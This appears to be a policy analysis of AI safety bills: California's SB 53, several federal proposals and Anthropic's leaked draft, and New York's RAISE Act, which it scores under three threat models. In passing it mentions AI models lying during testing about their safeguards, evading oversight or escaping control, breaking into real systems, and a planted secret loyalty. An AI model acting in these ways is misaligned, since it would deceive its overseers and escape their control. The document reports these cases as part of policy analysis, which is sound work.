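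SB 53 is more specific than SB 1047 about internal use. SB 1047 required developers to assess a covered model's risks before using it. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It also added the confidential summaries that developers send to the state. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls SB 53 the first law anywhere to require reports of dangerous deception by an AI system. One example is a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards work, if the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

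The whistleblower chapter became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It protects employees who report false statements in a company's framework or transparency reports, and the attorney general must summarize whistleblower reports for the legislature every year, starting in 2027. But late amendments removed contractors, so the chapter doesn't protect outside auditors or people hired from outside to try to make a model misbehave. In 2026, for example, an outside partner built the exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, and that partner's staff would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

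Wiener's office collected praise for the bill, including from Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, who called it "a triumph for transparency and trust". The computer scientist Stuart Russell applauded the legislature and said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and California had traded away provisions on safety and liability. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, also called it much weaker than SB 1047, which would have made large companies liable for catastrophes their models caused.

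These verdicts mostly use different baselines, so someone could agree with all of them. Russell compared SB 53 with having almost no rules, while Winshell and Transformer compared it with the bill Newsom had vetoed. Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University used both baselines. He called the law "perhaps the best that we could hope for" given the hostility to regulation, but thought it relied on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable (Munoz 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*).

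The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that SB 53's main duties applied only to developers with large revenues, even though a small company could also build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the same letter, they asked for gentler penalties and at least 60 days to correct violations. Their argument about small developers may be right, but it is poor evidence that they opposed the bill out of concern for safety.

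Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The final law has several features that Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, such as the 15-day reporting deadline and whistleblower rules that leave out contractors. But it lacks the liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework address only part of that concern, since a company can still write a weak framework. Anthropic's support therefore probably reflects what it thought could pass and what it would accept, as well as how much risk each bill would remove.

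### The Great American AI Act

Bullock said the threat he had in mind was serious risks to national security and public safety. He judged the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act to be the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Bullock praised the federal bill mainly for the powers it would give the Commerce Department, which could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, license auditors and revoke their licenses. Illinois also requires audits, but its law doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write detailed rules for them. Because AI companies choose and pay the auditors, Bullock expected auditors to compete by causing the companies as little trouble as possible. He also wanted the federal government to start building expertise early, since it can't do so within days of an emergency. He called the lack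 of effective whistleblower protections "a serious defect", but considered a flawed clause slightly better than none. Representative Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix this.

The deciding factor in Bullock's verdict was the three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock thinks judges would look at what a law does as well as what it says. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Under that reading, the override would cover much more than the three frontier AI laws. It would almost certainly cancel a Texas law against developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also stop states from passing stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which worried him more. He could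 have accepted a narrower trade in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject.

Suppose the federal framework would remove 12% of the harm an evaluator expects, and the state laws it cancels would have removed 5%. The trade is worthwhile only if the future state laws it blocks would have removed less than another 7%. Two people with the same fears about AI and the same opinion of every clause could therefore disagree about the framework, with one rejecting it because they expect California to pass strong laws soon and the other accepting it because they expect deadlock there.

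In July, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the proposal as the FRONTIER Act. That version overrode state frontier AI laws but exempted child safety laws, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). This made it closer to the trade Bullock could accept, so his verdict on the June draft doesn't necessarily apply to it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

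On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill thus covered both misuse and misalignment.

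The critics objected mainly to how the bill would work. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits they could. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

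Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, which could be important gains for someone who mainly fears misalignment. He thought the weak enforcement outweighed them, and he objected that under it the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. Nat Purser of the auditing nonprofit AVERI argued that a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

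That criticism recalls Anthropic's own statement in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once people knew which safety practices worked. Anthropic's draft came out a little over two years later, and under it such rules would require another act of Congress. Anthropic could answer that nobody has yet established the best practices, but a bill could let an agency set standards once somebody does.

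Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording of the state override was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Mowshowitz, one of the critics, thought the company feared a government that enforced rules against Anthropic more than one that couldn't enforce them against everyone. That fear would be understandable after the Pentagon's actions against the company. It could come from commercial interest, concern about abuse of government power, or both, and the draft's text doesn't show which.

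### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December, Congress had three proposals that left stronger state laws in place. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues compared them in the newsletter Transformer.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
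|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block | Government must approve first | Government can block |
| Federal safety rules | No binding standards | A licensing system | Models must meet government standards |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Government can require them |

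Transformer ranked the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, despite the 18-month wait for most of its measures. It mentioned the government evaluators and the liability for unintended actions a model takes against outsiders, but gave the most weight to the power to limit how fast capabilities grow. CAISI, the government's testing center, could make a company set and follow limits on that growth or on what goes into developing its models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

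None of the illustrative bill's six provisions grants a power like this. The ranking would make sense to someone who thinks oversight can't make a highly capable misaligned system safe. It would also make sense to someone who fears a coup, because very fast progress could give one company an overwhelming lead. Transformer praised the draft for tackling AI that improves itself but didn't say which of these outcomes it feared more, so its ranking can't be counted as a verdict from either camp.

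People could also agree that the bill is the strongest without thinking it is the best. Someone who fears that a president would misuse control over AI companies could oppose it for that reason, and business groups could oppose it because of its cost.

### A minimum that different groups accepted

The coalition letter of September 2026 shows what groups with different concerns could agree on. A few days earlier, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Senate negotiators disagreed about how far a bill should go. The Senate draft that Stan described would have overridden state law and given AI companies a duty of care.

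Twenty organizations and five individuals signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on catastrophic risks; Common Sense Media, which focuses on children; Common Cause, which focuses on democratic government; Consumer Reports; and the Institute for Family Studies. All accepted the same minimum of binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

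People with different fears can agree on this minimum partly because it leaves the content of the standards open. A signatory worried about biological weapons can expect the government to require tests of the laboratory advice that models give, and one worried about loss of control can expect checks on how companies contain their models. They might disagree once an agency had to choose what to require first. Similarly, the clause on state law protects both a state's child safety law and its rules for frontier developers, so groups that care about only one of these still have a reason to support it.

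The signatories left whistleblower protections out of the minimum, although their letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. They almost certainly saw some value in such protections, since two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had sponsored SB 53, which contains them. The list shows what the coalition thought every federal framework should include, and a provision can be valuable without meeting that test. Perhaps not every group cared about whistleblowers, or perhaps the clause seemed less at risk in the negotiations. The letter came two weeks before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, so the signatories might have drawn up a different list in October.

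The minimum separates the December proposals more clearly than a count of provisions does. The revised FRONTIER Act fails it because it sets no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet it if government evaluators count as independent. Some signatories might still not endorse that draft, since it could meet the minimum and contain something they dislike.

### What the record can show

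Differences in threat models probably don't explain most of the disagreement over bills, since people who name the same threats often disagree about a bill and people who name different threats often agree. Anthropic's October draft lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as threats, and many of the safety advocates who criticized it name the same ones. SB 1047's three sponsors described different dangers but supported the same text.

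Both patterns could still mislead. Groups that sponsor a bill have usually agreed to defend it, so their unity shows little about how each would have scored the bill's provisions. Someone writing to legislators also has a reason to mention every danger that might win a vote, so an author who lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control may worry almost entirely about one of them. None of the authors says how much of the expected harm comes from each threat.

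Their stated reasons suggest that factors other than threat models shaped these verdicts. The override of state law decided Bullock's verdict on the federal draft. Ball objected that the dangers were unproven and opposed liability for open models, while Anthropic objected to costs and premature rules. But these reasons can also depend on a threat model. Someone who thinks catastrophe is years away will find it easier to demand proof first, and someone who expects it soon may accept clumsy rules. Anthropic's August letter made much the same point, attributing the experts' disagreement over SB 1047 partly to a dilemma in which fast progress makes regulation urgent but also means that nobody yet knows which rules work.

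Comparing verdicts by the same author avoids part of this problem, because a person's fears probably change less in a few months than a bill does. Mowshowitz and Anthropic each judged two versions of SB 1047, and their verdicts changed with the text, which shows that they were responding to its details. But these comparisons can't show how much an author's fears affect the verdict. Showing that would require two authors who differ only in what they fear, and the record contains no such pair.

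The verdicts also come from a few people who don't judge independently. Calvin, Bullock, Mowshowitz and Hashim appear repeatedly, and Hashim's article on Anthropic's draft quotes the other three, so counting their reactions as four separate observations would exaggerate the agreement. People with strong opinions are more likely to publish them. A reader who thought about half of SB 1047 had survived the August amendments had less reason to write an article than one who considered the bill ruined or rescued, so published verdicts probably look more divided than informed opinion as a whole.

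The wording of these verdicts also does not translate into retention shares. Mowshowitz wrote "severely weakened" about a change that he hoped would make little practical difference. If a researcher converted that phrase into a retention share of 0.2, most of the apparent disagreement between Mowshowitz and someone who called the same change minor would come from the conversion.

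## New York's RAISE Act scored under each threat model

A single reader can isolate the effect of the threat model by scoring one law three times, changing only the assumed threat. Comparing different authors wouldn't isolate it, because no two in the public record differ only in what they fear. New York's RAISE Act suits the exercise because its text changed so much. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, the legislature passed a shorter version that June, and amendments that Governor Hochul had demanded replaced the whole text in March 2026.

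### Three texts of one law

The next table compares three texts. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the bill as introduced, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version that passed. The third is the Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is identical to the Senate bill that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

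| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Safety framework | Must set out protections that would reduce the risk | Same, plus tests for evading control | Must explain how the developer handles ten topics |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, near misses included | Same | 72 hours, mostly after someone is hurt; 24 if danger is imminent |
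| Who receives them | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Same | January 1, 2027 |

Summaries differ on when the audit requirement was removed. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 still required audits and protected whistleblowers, and her amendments removed both provisions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written the week the bill passed, reports that legislators had already removed them.

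The bill texts show that MultiState is right. The March text has an audit duty and a separate section on employees, and the June text has neither. The 2026 act names the June versions, S6953-B and A6453-B, as the law it repeals, so Hochul's amendments can't have removed an audit duty. Cooley's summary seems to mix two versions. Its definition of a large developer, with a $5 million threshold for a single model, comes from the March text, while its fines come from the June text. Anyone who relied on it would think the governor made two cuts that the legislature had already made.

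The June ban was broader than some descriptions of it. MultiState describes a ban on releasing a model that the developer "determined" would create an unreasonable risk. The June text has no such condition, so a developer could not have escaped the ban by declining to look for the risk. The ban also covered internal use, because the text defined "deploy" as using a model as well as making it available to others. Training, development and evaluation were exempt, but a company that used a dangerous unreleased model on its own accounts could have broken the law. Under the amended act, only making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it.

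The cut in fines was steepest for the biggest developers. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its frontier models would have faced a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text and up to $10 million under the June text. Under the amended act, it faces up to $1 million. For developers that had spent less than $200 million, the June text allowed larger fines than the March text. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation. The amended act provides only for fines, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

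### What changed after June 2025

The ratings below show how much each change matters to someone who fears only one threat. "Low" means little or no effect. "Negative" means an addition makes the threat worse.

| Change from the June text | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: ban on risky models | High | High | Low | It could stop a release and some internal uses, but its definition of harm left out seizures of power. |
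| Lost: reports of near misses | Medium | High | Low | Near misses warn of stolen weights and failing controls, but plotters won't report themselves. |
| Lost: nine-tenths of the fines, and court orders | Medium | Medium | Low | Weak penalties make every remaining duty easier to ignore. |
| Lost: coverage based on training cost instead of revenue | Medium | Low | Low | A company with little revenue can still build a model that helps attackers. |
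| Lost: state access to the unredacted safety protocol | Low | Low | Low | Officials could have read what a company withheld, but only if they asked. |
| Lost: more than nine months of operation | Low | Low | Low | No AI catastrophe happened in 2026 before December, though the state missed some reports. |
| Gained: regular summaries of risks from internal use | Low | Medium | Low | Officials hear about unreleased models, but not about plans to seize power. |
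| Gained: an office that can write rules | Medium | Medium | Negative | It could add reporting duties, but it puts an agency under the governor between the reports and the attorney general. |
| Gained: security against insiders | Low | Low | Medium | Developers must explain how they stop unauthorized changes to unreleased models by their own people. |
| Gained: a summary of risk assessments with each release | Low | Low | Low | It may appear only on the day attackers get the model. |
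| Gained: 24-hour warning of imminent danger | Low | Low | Low | Few events meet the definition of an incident in the first place. |
| Gained: disclosure of major owners | Low | Low | Low | The state already knows who runs the largest developers. |
| Changed: definition of catastrophe | Low | Low | Negative | It counts smaller disasters, but excludes lawful activity of the federal government. |

For someone who fears only misuse, the amended act has less than half the value of the June text. It dropped the ban, the only clause that could have kept a dangerous model away from attackers. The remaining provisions mainly require developers to publish a safety and security plan and follow it.

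Someone who fears only misalignment loses more, probably well over half of the bill's value. Like SB 1047, the June text required developers to report dangerous near misses, such as a critical failure of their controls. It would have taken effect around March 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The amended list of reportable events probably excludes it because nobody was hurt. During the negotiations, legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, but not the longer list of events. The new summaries of internal risk make up for part of that loss.

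The June text had little value for someone who fears only power concentration, but most of that value survives. Under the June text, incident reports went straight to the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. The new office only has to consider passing them on, though from 2028 it must send an annual report to legislative leaders of both parties. The rule on insiders could make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model, unless the plotter is an executive who can authorize the change.

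These ratings are one reader's judgements, and others could reasonably disagree. Hochul mainly complained that the June text was too vague. A reader who agrees may doubt that a court could have decided which risks were "unreasonable", and would rate the ban lower. Someone who expects attackers to download an equally capable open-weight model a few months later would also rate it lower. If the ban rated only Medium against misuse, roughly half of the June text would survive under that reader's ratings.

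The new office is the hardest item to rate because its value depends on rules it hasn't written. The act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for reports of near misses again, which would restore much of the value the act lost for someone who fears misalignment. Hochul didn't announce the office's first full-time employee, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, until September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there are no outcomes to check the ratings against.

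The exercise would be more reliable if several people rated the changes separately before anyone gave a verdict on the whole act. Otherwise they might fit their ratings to a verdict they had already reached, as the gun policy experts may have done.

### Starting from the March text

A second set of ratings covers what legislators changed before the bill passed.

| Change from the March text | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Reason |
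|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: annual audit | Medium | Medium | Medium | An outsider would have read the unredacted documents and reported on the developer's compliance. |
| Lost: whistleblower section | Low | Medium | Medium | It protected warnings to the attorney general even about legal conduct, but only if they concerned critical harm. |
| Lost: fines that grow with training costs | Medium | Medium | Low | A fixed maximum hardly deters the biggest developers. |
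| Lost: responsibility for harm that a model makes easier | Medium | Low | Low | The June text counted an attacker's harm only if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it. |
| Lost: yearly totals of training compute costs | Low | Low | Low | A total in dollars doesn't show who uses the models or for what. |
| Lost: safety protocol before a newcomer trains its first frontier model | Low | Low | Low | It started early enough to help, but didn't apply to the established developers. |
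| Gained: tests for evading control | Low | Medium | Low | Developers would have had to describe how they checked for this. |
| Gained: incident reports to a second agency | Low | Low | Low | Another agency might notice what the first one missed. |

Adding these changes to the later ones gives a different set of verdicts.

| Only fear | Measured from the June text | Measured from the March text |
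|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Less than half survives | Less than half, and somewhat worse |
| Misalignment | Well under half survives | Well under half, and somewhat worse |
| Power concentration | Most of a small value survives | Less than half survives |

The assessment changes most for power concentration because the June text dropped the audit and the whistleblower section, which made up much of the March text's protection against that threat. Both could get information past a company's leaders. The June text kept the ban and the incident reports, which matter more for the other two threats.

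The size of this shift depends partly on other laws. Bores's office told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section. If so, deleting the section made little difference under any threat model, and about half of the March text would survive for someone who fears only power concentration. Spangler reports that the attorney general's office has publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development. But the portal can't protect workers from being fired, so its value also depends on the labor law.

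The June text is the right baseline for judging what Hochul's amendments did, and the March text is the right one for judging the whole process. Using the March text may overstate the loss, however, because sponsors sometimes include clauses they expect to trade away.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator reporting how much of a bill's value survived later changes should state which earlier version they are comparing against and give the range across threat models. For the RAISE Act, compared with the June 2025 text, the verdicts range from well under half of the value surviving to most of a small value surviving. An average would hide this disagreement and obscure that the most favorable verdict comes from the threat model under which the bill had the least value to begin with.

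Losing the ban, the near-miss reports and the larger fines weakens the act under all three threat models, though not equally. The amended act isn't clearly better than the June text under any of them. Someone who wants to improve the law could therefore start with higher fines or a longer list of incidents without first deciding which threat is worst.

Where numbers are available, an evaluator can add a break-even threat share, the share at which the verdict crosses some chosen line. Suppose someone judging the illustrative bill worries only about misuse and power concentration, and gives misuse a share q of the expected harm. The original bill is worth 20q + 12(1 − q), or 12 + 8q, and the final law is worth 6q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − 2q. Retention is exactly one half when

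8 − 2q = (12 + 8q) / 2

which gives q = 1/3. Anyone who assigns misuse more than a third of the harm should say that less than half of the bill survived, and anyone who assigns it less should say that more than half did. A reader can use this result without knowing their exact threat shares, because they only have to decide which side of one third they are on.

The break-even share also depends on the scores. If testing scored 6 against misuse instead of 9, the break-even share would rise from 33% to 44%. An evaluator should therefore report how much the share changes when the least certain score is changed.

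When an evaluator weighs all three threats, the break-even point depends on the share given to each. Subtracting half of the original bill's score from the final law's score leaves −4 for misuse, −1 for misalignment and +2 for power concentration. The final law therefore keeps more than half of the original bill's illustrative score only if twice the share for power concentration exceeds four times the share for misuse plus the share for misalignment. The evaluator with shares of 10/30/60 meets this condition, since 1.2 is more than 0.7, and the two other mixed evaluators don't.

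Some disputes have no break-even share. For someone who worries only about misuse and misalignment, the illustrative bill scores below one half however they weight the two threats, because it scores below one half on each alone. The RAISE Act also has no break-even share under all three threats if the March text is the baseline. With the June text as the baseline, a break-even share exists, but it can't be calculated from ratings given in words. Power concentration would probably need a very large share to reach it, because the June text did little about that threat.

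### What the sponsors, the governor and others said

The sponsors were more positive about the act than any of these verdicts. Senator Andrew Gounardes called the final deal "the strongest law in the country" in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and Bores said they had moved it beyond California's SB 53. Both were comparing it with other states' laws, and perhaps with Hochul's first offer. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that her opening proposal crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53. The final act improves on that proposal under most threat models, since it added the shorter deadline and the office's power to write rules.

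Bores's priorities also explain some of his satisfaction. When he introduced the bill, he circulated a memo saying that AI companies needed to do four things: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The March text required all four. Of these, the June text kept only the safety plan and incident disclosure, and both remained in the final act after Hochul's amendments. His list did not include the ban on risky models, which rates highest against misuse and misalignment.

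Hochul described the act as "strong, sensible AI regulation" and contrasted it with federal inaction. She also praised it for creating a common benchmark with California (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the similarity between the two states' laws. Someone who wants companies to face the same rules everywhere could count a cut to the act as an improvement if it brought New York closer to California, regardless of its effect on risk.

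Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded both states but called their laws "the starting point, not the finish line". His comment is compatible with every verdict in the table because it doesn't cover how much the amendments removed.

None of these speakers tied a verdict to misuse, misalignment or power concentration, so their statements can't confirm or refute the ratings. The differences between their verdicts have more to do with the comparison each speaker chose. Hochul's view of what the law should contain may also have changed since she signed it. In September 2026, after the summer's test incidents, she said New York could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which none of the three texts had required.
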